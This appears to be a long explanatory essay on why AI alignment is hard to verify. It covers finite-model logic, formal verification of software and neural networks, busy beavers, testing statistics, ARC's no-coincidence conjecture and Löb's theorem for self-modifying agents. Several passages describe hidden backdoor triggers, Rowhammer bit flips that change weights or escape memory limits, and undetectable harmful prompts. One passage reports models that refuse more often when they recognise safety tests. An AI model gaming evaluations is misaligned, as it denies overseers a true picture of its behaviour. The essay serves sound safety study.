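*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues that restricting AI systems to finite machines that halt does not make alignment verifiable. It relies on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

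Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns sentences of first-order logic, which can describe all or some of the objects in a structure and the relations between them. "Everybody has a friend" is such a sentence, and a social network with finitely many members is a finite structure. A program can check whether the sentence is true of a given network by going through its members. The theorem states that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

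The proof is another reduction from the halting problem:

1. Given a Turing machine M, write a sentence that describes a complete run of M. The objects are moments in time and squares of the tape. The sentence specifies the starting position, requires each moment to follow from the one before by M's rules, and adds that M halts at some moment.
2. If M halts, its run is finite, and the record of that run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, no such finite structure exists.
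3. So the opposite sentence is true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts.
4. Suppose an algorithm could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. We could run M and the algorithm side by side until either M halted or the opposite sentence appeared on the list. That would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. He states in a corollary that checking one finite machine is decidable. But an AI system that modifies itself might turn into any finite machine, so a guarantee would have to cover all of them.

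Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies nothing about any single finite machine, or about all machines up to a given size, since there are only finitely many of those. If a computer has a terabyte of memory and cannot get more, even a program that rewrites itself has a finite set of possible states, because its code is stored in that terabyte. The theorem also does not stop people from proving a particular sentence for structures of every size. For example, programmers have used induction to prove that sorting programs work on lists of any length. The theorem rules out a method that would recognise every such truth, but the builder of one system needs to prove only one of them. It would apply if the system could acquire unlimited hardware and someone wanted an automatic method to certify whatever it became.

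Gumbau Mezquita's second argument does concern single machines. He shows that checking one finite structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, if the specification is written in a sufficiently expressive logic. He infers that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications allow no verification method faster than exponential. That inference is too strong, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time methods. The hardness result also applies only to the worst case, and he notes that many specifications are easier. He is right that no verifier for such a logic can be sound, complete and fast, and designers of verifiers have long responded by giving up completeness.

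### What a proof costs

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its verification took 20 person-years. The proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code. Because verification took so much work, hardly anyone else verified their software.

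Such proofs now take far less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and describes its limits.

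Claude turned 239 of the existing tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so random testing could try only a minute fraction of them. The theorems assume that the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as the researchers modeled it. They cover only the code that the tests run, so other functions in the same libraries may still have bugs. Claude had to repair bugs in some libraries before it could prove the theorems, and it found no proof for some tests.

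The proofs total about 180 million lines, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Nobody will read them, or needs to, because the proof checker verifies them.

The proof that took 20 person-years can't be compared directly with those that took weeks, because the theorems differ in strength. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. Most of the library proofs show only that a program does not crash, which could be true of a decompression library that returned the wrong file every time. Claude went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows the published standard.

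The choice of processor also limits the result, because most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic presented what it believes is the first published proof of its kind for x86. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof covers the whole behaviour of a Linux process that runs one program. Both projects work on the compiled program instead of the source code, so their theorems hold even if the compiler has bugs.

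### Small programs that nobody can settle

Making proofs easier to produce does not make every program provable, and some very short programs remain unprovable. The clearest evidence comes from the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. A player chooses a number of states, n, and looks for the Turing machine with n states and two symbols that runs longest on an empty tape before it halts. S(n) is the number of steps that machine takes. A state is what Turing called a condition of the machine, and ten rules fully describe a machine with five states.

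Anyone who knew S(n) could determine whether each n-state machine halts on an empty tape, because a machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never stop. So no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. People can still find individual values by examining the machines, and the values of n they can solve show how large a program can get before it becomes hard to analyze.

In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that S(5) = 47,176,870, the first new busy beaver value in over forty years. Their proof settles whether each five-state machine halts by going through 181,385,789 machines that stand for all the others. They wrote it in Coq, now called Rocq, and a computer checked it.

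Machines with six states are far harder. One of them halts only after more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps, where 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that nobody could physically write such numbers out in standard notation. Simulation is therefore useless for finding out whether a six-state machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, on a site that the researchers maintain, listed 608 essentially different machines as still undecided on 30 October 2026.

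The best known of these is Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, to give 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly never halt. But this is a heuristic argument, not a proof, and no known method of proof works on this rule, simple as it is.

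Standard set theory cannot settle whether some machines with somewhat more states halt. One such Turing machine lists all the proofs in set theory and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by the second incompleteness theorem set theory cannot prove that it does. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the record for the smallest known machine of this kind. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built one with 7,910 states in 2016, and by August 2025 the record was 432. It fell four times in eleven days in October 2026, twice with help from ChatGPT, and on 21 October it stood at 215. People have settled every machine with up to five states, so the smallest machine that set theory cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20.

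Even when a proof exists, it may be extremely long. No computable formula can take a program's length and give an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof that the program never halts. If one existed, we could decide which programs have such proofs by checking every text up to the limit, but no algorithm can decide this.

These machines are a warning to engineers about what a safety proof should depend on. Researchers found them by looking for the hardest cases, but an engineer can choose easy ones. The pump's program could even contain a copy of Antihydra. As long as nothing Antihydra does affects the list of doses or the check before each dose, the invariant still holds and the proof is just as short. But if the pump gave a large dose when Antihydra halted, nobody today could prove the pump safe.

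### From the specification to the world

The theorem about the pump concerns the doses that a program orders. The patient's safety also depends on the valve, the tube and the strength of the drug in the bag, which affect the dose that arrives.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a way to cover this gap for AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be only an upper limit on the probability of harm. For the pump, the world model might include a range of possible leaks and a small chance that a nurse hangs the wrong bag.

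Andrew Dickson objected the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof establishes facts about a system of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to start from. Even with such rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the present state of the world than anyone can collect. He concluded that people should be very sceptical of promises that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI.

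The two sides agree that a guarantee holds only relative to a model, but they disagree about whether people can make good enough models for the cases that matter. Allowing for uncertainty answers part of Dickson's objection, since a model with a generous range of leaks can be correct without being precise, but doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to include. A probability calculated from such a model may also look more trustworthy than it is, because it leaves out the probability that the model is wrong.

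The verifier takes much less work than it did in 2024, as the 123 libraries show, and this removes one reason for doubting the proposal. The other two parts have not improved as much. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company verifies software, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method, but a claim that a system has been formally verified gives him little confidence that it is correct, because people mean many different things by the phrase and verified systems can still have bugs.

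The gap exists even when the world to be modelled is another piece of software. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By 9 November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. To check that the copies matched the originals, the agents ran both on tens of thousands of inputs, so only testing links the proofs to the real program. For software that is strong evidence, because tests are easy to run and anyone can repeat them. Nobody can test a model of a hospital ward in the same way, let alone a model of a national economy.

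The gap is narrowest when the specification concerns only the computer itself. Proving that a program cannot write outside its own memory requires a model of the processor, which engineers designed and documented, but no model of human beings. Proofs are therefore better suited to the sandbox around an AI system, or to the monitor that supervises it, than to the effects of its advice. Even there, the model of the computer can be wrong. In 2014 researchers showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in neighboring rows. A program could use this effect, known as Rowhammer, to change memory it had no permission to touch, without breaking any rule in the processor's manual.

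## Checking a trained neural network

Nobody chooses each part of a neural network with a proof in mind, as the engineer could when writing the pump's program. A network is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure adjusts in small steps until the outputs on many examples are good enough. The trained network is still a program, made of additions, multiplications and one other very simple operation. But it has nothing like the pump's list of recent doses, which the engineer included to support an invariant, so anyone who wants to show that the network never gives a forbidden output has to start from the weights.

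### A logic formula inside a network

A feed-forward network passes its input through each layer once to produce an output. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual function in verification research is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

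In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits makes a ReLU network produce an output that meets given linear conditions. If the conditions describe a forbidden output, the network is safe when no such input exists, so proving safety is a coNP problem.

If a bad input exists, a list of which ReLU nodes are on for that input serves as a short proof. Each node is either on, passing its total along, or off, giving zero, so the network is linear once the list is fixed, and linear programming can find a bad input in polynomial time. Without the list, a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider.

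One can prove that the question is as hard as anything in NP by building a network that encodes a logic formula, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a compact construction. For example, the formula could be "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c)", where a, b and c are each true or false.

1. Give each variable one input, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
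2. From each input *z*, compute two scores. The "true" score is 2·ReLU(*z* − ½) − 2·ReLU(*z* − 1), which stays at 0 up to *z* = ½ and then climbs to 1 at *z* = 1. The "false" score is its mirror image, 1 at *z* = 0 and 0 from ½ upwards.
3. For each bracket, add the scores of its three parts and cap the total *s* at 1, by computing ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1).
4. Output the sum of the three brackets.

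The inputs 0, 1, 0 make every bracket true, and the output is 3. The inputs 1, 1, 0 make the second bracket false, and the output is 2. Using inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't help. For example, 0, 0.75, 0 gives 2.5. The output is 3 only if every bracket gets its maximum score. Each bracket must then contain a part with a positive score, and rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 makes that part true. The network can therefore output 3 if and only if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula.

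This network has 19 nodes besides its inputs. A formula with *n* variables and *m* brackets gives a network with 4*n* + 2*m* + 1 such nodes, so the network's size grows only linearly with the formula's. A fast method for deciding whether such a network can reach a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

The result is conditional on P ≠ NP and concerns the worst case, so the problem might still be easy under some natural restriction. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with only four nodes in each layer, although it is easy with one. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian which suggests that the hardness also survives small random changes to the network. Even with random noise added to every weight of a hard network, no sound and complete verifier is fast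 on average, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

### Harder questions and larger models

Wurm's September 2026 paper sorts security questions about ReLU networks by their logical form. Several have the form "for every input, nothing bad happens", and these are all coNP-complete. They include whether the output can leak a private part of the input, whether a higher income can ever lower a credit score, and whether a decision would change if the applicant belonged to another group.

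Backdoors are harder to check for. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants through the training data, so that adding a small pattern, the trigger, to an input produces the output the attacker wants. Looking for one means asking whether there is a trigger that works for every input in some range, so a question about all inputs sits inside a question about triggers. Wurm proved that this combined question is one level above coNP when triggers are built from a finite set of values. Even a machine that instantly answered any question about a single trigger could not settle it with a polynomial number of questions, unless some complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. Wurm contrasts this worst-case result with a construction by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that plants a particular backdoor no efficient detector can find if standard cryptographic assumptions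 hold.

The weights can also change, because an attacker using Rowhammer, or radiation, could flip bits in the memory that stores them. Deciding whether any small change to the weights makes the network unsafe is hard even if the network has no ReLU. Such a network only multiplies and adds, and all the earlier questions are easy for it. But when the weights can vary, each node multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value. The question then becomes whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

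All these results treat the network's numbers as exact, but real hardware rounds them. Verification is still hard with rounded numbers. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found verification in finite-width arithmetic to be PSPACE-complete when the specification can refer to individual bits.

Language models are transformers, networks that read texts of varying length and use a mechanism called attention to draw on other positions in the text when processing each one. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that, for transformers that accept or reject texts, it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether one accepts any text at all, or whether two accept the same texts. Like the limit on chess, this one does not depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

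The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can check a very long text. It can be built to accept only texts that correctly count up, step by step, to about 2 to the power 2ᴺ, while its size grows only polynomially with N. For N = 10, that number has more than 300 digits. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts may be too long to fit in the universe, but a verifier must still determine whether the transformer accepts any text at all.

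In Bergsträßer and colleagues' transformers, attention picks out only the position with the highest score, whereas a language model blends many positions. More importantly here, their transformers accept texts of any length, whereas a deployed model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. If a text that fits the window makes the model give a forbidden output, running the model once on that text confirms it. So for a window of modest size, the question of whether such a text exists falls back into NP, and the safety claim that none exists falls back into coNP. This makes the problem much easier in theory, but trying every text is still impractical. With 100,000 possible pieces of text at each position, a window of 1,000 positions already allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

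A transformer with unlimited precision and running time can simulate any Turing machine. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) applies Rice's theorem to such transformers and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether they are aligned. She adds that this result does not apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision, and that the limit for those models is NP-hardness.

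A network with a fixed number of nodes can do the work of an endless tape if its outputs are repeatedly fed back in as inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows this for a ReLU network with only four inputs and four outputs. The tape is stored in the digits of two of the four numbers. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number in binary, and a ReLU network, whose output changes continuously, cannot read off a first digit that switches abruptly from 0 to 1. The paper therefore writes the tape in base 4 and uses only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3. The fourth number is a flag that turns on and stays on if the network ever reads an invalid digit.

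How hard it is to verify such a network depends on how many rounds it may run. If the limit is small enough that all the rounds could be run, deciding whether the network can reach a forbidden state is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, a hundred digits can allow about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, and the problem is complete for NEXP, a class known to be larger than NP. With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

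The undecidable case needs fractions with unlimited digits. On a real computer, which might give each of the four numbers 32 bits, the question is decidable, though brute force would take far too long. The limited cases are closer to real use, because a network that steers a vehicle runs many times a second and its designers want to know where the vehicle can end up after some number of rounds. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the number of steps is what makes verification hard, since it is hard even with four nodes per layer.

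### What verifiers achieve

People still verify networks despite these obstacles. The simplest sound method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 0 and 1, for example, the verifier calculates a range that must contain each first-layer node's output, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the last layer. If the final range contains no forbidden value, the verifier has proved that no input between 0 and 1 can produce one.

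The ranges are often too wide because the method does not track how the nodes depend on one another. If the output is the difference between two nodes that both compute *x*, it is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 nodes in its middle layer to give at least 0.5 on a certain square of inputs. The range method could prove this for a smaller square covering 49% of the area but failed at 64%. For the whole square, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002.

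This is evidence about one crude method more than about Agarwal's impossibility theorem, though she counts it as confirmation. Modern verifiers track some of the dependencies, and when the result is still inconclusive they split the problem, either by dividing the region of inputs or by treating "this node is on" and "this node is off" as separate cases. Each piece is easier, and for a network with 32 such nodes this would soon produce a proof or a counterexample. In large networks the number of pieces may become unmanageably large, which is consistent with the problem being NP-complete.

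Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in July. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit, often around two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or about 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The networks were varied, but most were small.

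| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on turns for aircraft that might collide (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | For stated ranges of five inputs, the output obeys a given rule |
| Control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | From every permitted state in a bounded space, the system stays within its limits |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class |
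| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to one pixel, or to as many as all of them |

These vision transformers were made shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a million times as many. The difficulty of verification depends on how much the input may change as well as on the number of parameters, so a verifier can handle a huge image classifier if only one pixel may change.

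The 94% is a share of problems that people selected for a contest. Some benchmark organisers left out problems that were too easy, and other organisers included problems known to be out of reach. A deliberately simple tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries one round of range calculations still solved 1,551 of the contest problems. The second-placed tool solved 3,108, and its makers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

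Most of the properties in the competition are also local. A proof that small changes to one photograph never change its label applies only to that photograph, so each new photograph needs its own proof. Global properties can be proved when the input is short. The control tasks have only two to six input numbers, and the verifier checks every state.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, much as an engineer can choose a restricted language, but this makes the network less accurate. Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way. Ordinary classifiers get about 99% of the same test pictures right. For some of the six, he allowed each colour value to change by 2 on a scale of 255. The most accurate of these got 85% of the pictures right, but the verifier could guarantee only 60%. A narrower network got 84% right and had guarantees for 66%. Across all six, the verifier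 had not finished 5% of the proofs after 1,000 seconds each.

Anyone can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. But when a tool reports that no counterexample exists, the competition's organisers have to trust that result unless another tool finds one. They found that one of the leading tools gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. To expose such mistakes, the competition includes 100 logic formulas encoded as networks, for which the organisers already know the correct answers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as proof-writing tools for ordinary software already do.

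Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but the network runs on rounded ones, so a property proved by the verifier may not hold when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues found that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network.

The specification is the larger obstacle for language models. Every property in the table is a statement about numbers. The sentence classifier, for example, is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human or asks for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof starts from that list. The proof covers a box around the lists for the paraphrases that the researchers generated. It doesn't show that every way of asking the question falls inside the box, and it doesn't verify the language model.

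### Testing instead of proving

Developers of large models therefore rely on tests. Suppose a company draws three million queries at random from real use, runs its model on all of them and finds no forbidden output. If the model failed on one query in a million, the chance of this result would be (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. So the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million. In general, if *n* random tests find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with the same confidence.

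At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million, though a strong result for most products, still allows 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the company would need three billion clean tests, and someone or something would have to judge every output correctly. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a single failure may do more damage if the system can copy itself or influence other systems.

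The calculation also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the tests. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of ten conversations about a certain medicine, and only one query in a hundred million mentions it. Three million tests would almost certainly miss the problem, and at first it would cause about one failure a day. If an epidemic then made the medicine the subject of one query in a thousand, the same model would fail 100,000 times a day, even though the test results were correct for the earlier mix of queries.

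An attacker deliberately changes the source of queries. Someone who finds a single input that works can send it as often as they like, and a backdoor's trigger may never occur in ordinary use. Developers also cannot count on filtering out such inputs, since Großmann reports a proof by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones.

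A model can also behave differently in tests than in use if it responds to signs that it is being tested. Großmann cites experiments in which models trained on texts describing safety evaluations then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that a good score may partly reflect familiarity with tests.

Agarwal argues that no finite set of observations can certify behaviour on infinitely many inputs. Her example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a hidden threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so its threshold must be at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with threshold 0.04 and a misaligned one with threshold 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries no inputs in that gap sees identical behaviour. A tester who rejects anything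 that might be misaligned would then reject the aligned classifier too.

Agarwal concludes from this and the NP-hardness result that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but never all three. The argument with the logic formula proves this for feed-forward networks if P ≠ NP. Her argument from observation is weaker than she claims. She states it for every fast procedure, including one that can examine the system's parameters, but the proof only considers what a procedure can learn from outputs. A verifier that can examine the classifier's parameters can check it quickly by reading the threshold.

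Even without looking inside the classifier, a tester who knows that it has just one threshold knows where to look, and a single test at the input 0.05 is nearly enough. An output of 1 shows that the classifier is aligned. An output of 0 shows that the threshold is 0.05 or more, so rejecting the classifier is a mistake only if the threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's argument does apply to testers who don't know the structure, which is roughly the position of people who test large language models today. She therefore advises anyone who claims that a system is safe to state which inputs the claim covers, what error rate it allows, and what it does not cover.

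### Arguments weaker than proof

There may be a third kind of evidence, between proof and testing, that uses a network's structure but falls short of a proof. Mathematicians already reason this way. They believe that every digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it, because an imbalance would be an astonishing coincidence and they see no reason for one. The argument that Antihydra almost certainly never halts is of the same type. The mathematician Timothy Gowers stated the idea as an informal principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

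The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to apply this principle to neural networks. A trained network does things that a network with random weights would practically never do, so there should be a reason, and a checker given that reason might be able to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tests the idea on a simpler object, a reversible circuit, which turns a string of bits into another string of the same length from which the input can be recovered.

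The conjecture concerns circuits on strings of 3*n* bits and the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. For a random circuit that would be a remarkable coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has about one chance in 2ⁿ of giving such an output, so one would expect about 2ⁿ hits. For *n* = 10 that is roughly a thousand, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checker which reads a circuit together with a piece of advice, and for which two things are true:

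1. For every circuit that has the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The first condition means that every coincidence of this kind has a short explanation. The second prevents the checker from accepting everything. If the checker also had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the advice would be a proof. The property is that something never happens for any input, so most theorists would expect some circuits to have it without a short proof. The conjecture is weaker because it allows the checker to be wrong about 1% of random circuits and about any circuit designed to make it fail. A checker of this kind would therefore not by itself be sound against a hostile developer.

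ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. Its researchers wrote in *A computational no-coincidence principle* that their belief in the whole research programme rested partly on the conjecture, but that they had not worked on it directly for some time. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), shows that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself under one plausible extra assumption. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture.

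The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile moved to a related idea with more immediate problems to work on. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* puts this idea, the matching sampling principle, at the centre of ARC's agenda. The principle is a conjecture that anything one can estimate by running a system on random inputs can be estimated at least as well by a calculation from the system's structure. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton discusses the problem that led ARC to the principle, which is how to estimate the chance of an output so rare that tests never produce it.

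Calculating probabilities from a system's structure could be very useful when events are too rare to measure by sampling. For example, the chance that twenty fair dice all land on six is one in 6²⁰, or about one in four million billion. Nobody could measure that by rolling them, but it is easy to calculate because the dice are independent. The nodes of a trained network are far from independent, and a calculation that ignores some connection between them may be badly wrong about the rare outputs that matter. In experiments on small transformers, methods that use the model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. Theoretical work has since turned to simpler, untrained networks with random weights.

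## Trusting the reasoning of a successor

In all the cases so far, people did the checking. An AI system that rewrites its own code, or builds another system to take over its work, also needs to check whether the new version will act well. It could look for a proof, as the pump's engineer did. But if the new version will act on proofs, the old one has to prove something about the reliability of proofs, and a theorem from 1955 limits how far any theory can do that.

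### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts a formal theory T will accept "if T proves C, then C is true" for every statement C. The logician Martin Löb showed that if T includes basic arithmetic with induction, it can prove this implication only when it already proves C, a result known as Löb's theorem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof in twelve lines. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then C". It also uses the fact that whenever T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.

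1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "T proves L". Together these two statements imply C, so T proves C.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough to repeat inside T. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves C".
3. We assumed that T proves "if T proves C, then C". Combined with step 2, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then C".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Therefore T also proves "T proves L", and with step 3 this gives a proof of C.

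If C is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to T proving its own consistency, and the conclusion is that T proves 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case.

### The obstacle for agents that act on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered agents that act only when they can prove the action will achieve their goal. Suppose the goal is safety, and agent A, which uses theory T, is deciding whether to switch on a faster successor, B. B follows the same rule and also uses T.

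1. Switching on B is an action, so A must first prove that it is safe. This means proving that everything B goes on to do will be safe.
2. A cannot go through B's actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be. If A could work out all of B's decisions in advance, it would have little need for B. So A has to reason from B's rule.
3. The rule lets A prove "if B takes action b, then T proves that b is safe".
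4. To conclude that b is safe, A also needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", and it needs this for every action B might consider.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including switching off a patient's ventilator. Since T presumably also proves that switching off the ventilator is unsafe, T would be inconsistent.

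A can approve B if B uses a weaker theory whose proofs A can show, in T, to be reliable. But then B's successor needs an even weaker theory.

For example, let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus the facts about the world that the agents need. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement C, the axiom "if T₀ proves C, then C". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on down to the tenth successor, which uses T₀. If no agent can do its job with less than T₀, the tenth successor cannot approve an eleventh.

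Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't remove the limit. An agent whose theory contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest can approve a successor at any one of these levels, but that level has a finite number, and each later successor must be at a lower level than the one before, so the chain still ends after finitely many steps.

This limit may not matter in practice. A short program can list the axioms of a theory with 10¹⁰⁰ levels. An agent that started with that theory could appoint a new successor every nanosecond for far longer than the present age of the universe. Each successor would use the theory one level down and lose only some very abstract theorems, such as the consistency of its own theory. The limit is more troubling in principle, because an agent that reasons correctly ought to be able to trust another that reasons the same way.

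### Ways out that keep the proofs

One solution is to let the successor reason but not act. The successor sends each proof to the original agent, which checks it line by line and then takes the action itself. This is proof-carrying code again, and it may be a good arrangement, since checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one. But *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) points out that it is wasteful. The original agent knows that its successor reasons correctly in T, and therefore that the proof will pass, yet it still has to carry out the whole check, which it can't do if the proof is astronomically long.

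The agent's programmers could instead add a rule that whenever a proof of A permits an action, a proof of "T proves A" permits it too. This rule is part of the agent's program and adds no axiom to T, so it does not contradict Löb's theorem. Weaver shows that the rule is not enough, because an agent may be able to prove "for every number n, T proves A(n)" without being able to prove "T proves that A(n) is true for every n".

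His example takes A(n) to be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n encodes no such proof, a calculation in T confirms this. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). T can reproduce this argument, so it proves that A(n) is provable in T for every n. But if T is consistent, it cannot prove that A(n) holds for every n, because that statement expresses T's own consistency.

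Weaver's solution adds a new term, "assertible", to the agent's language. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His axioms include "if A, then A is assertible" but not "if A is assertible, then A", because adopting the second would mean accepting all justifications at once, including any that relied on it. He also drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems, and even its own consistency, are assertible. A rule in the agent's program then lets the agent act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A.

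Weaver proves that if the arithmetic axioms he starts from are true, his theory never proves a false arithmetic statement or proves that one is assertible. But that proof comes from outside the theory, and the agent still can't infer A from "A is assertible". The programmers who gave the agent its rule therefore supply the trust that T could not.

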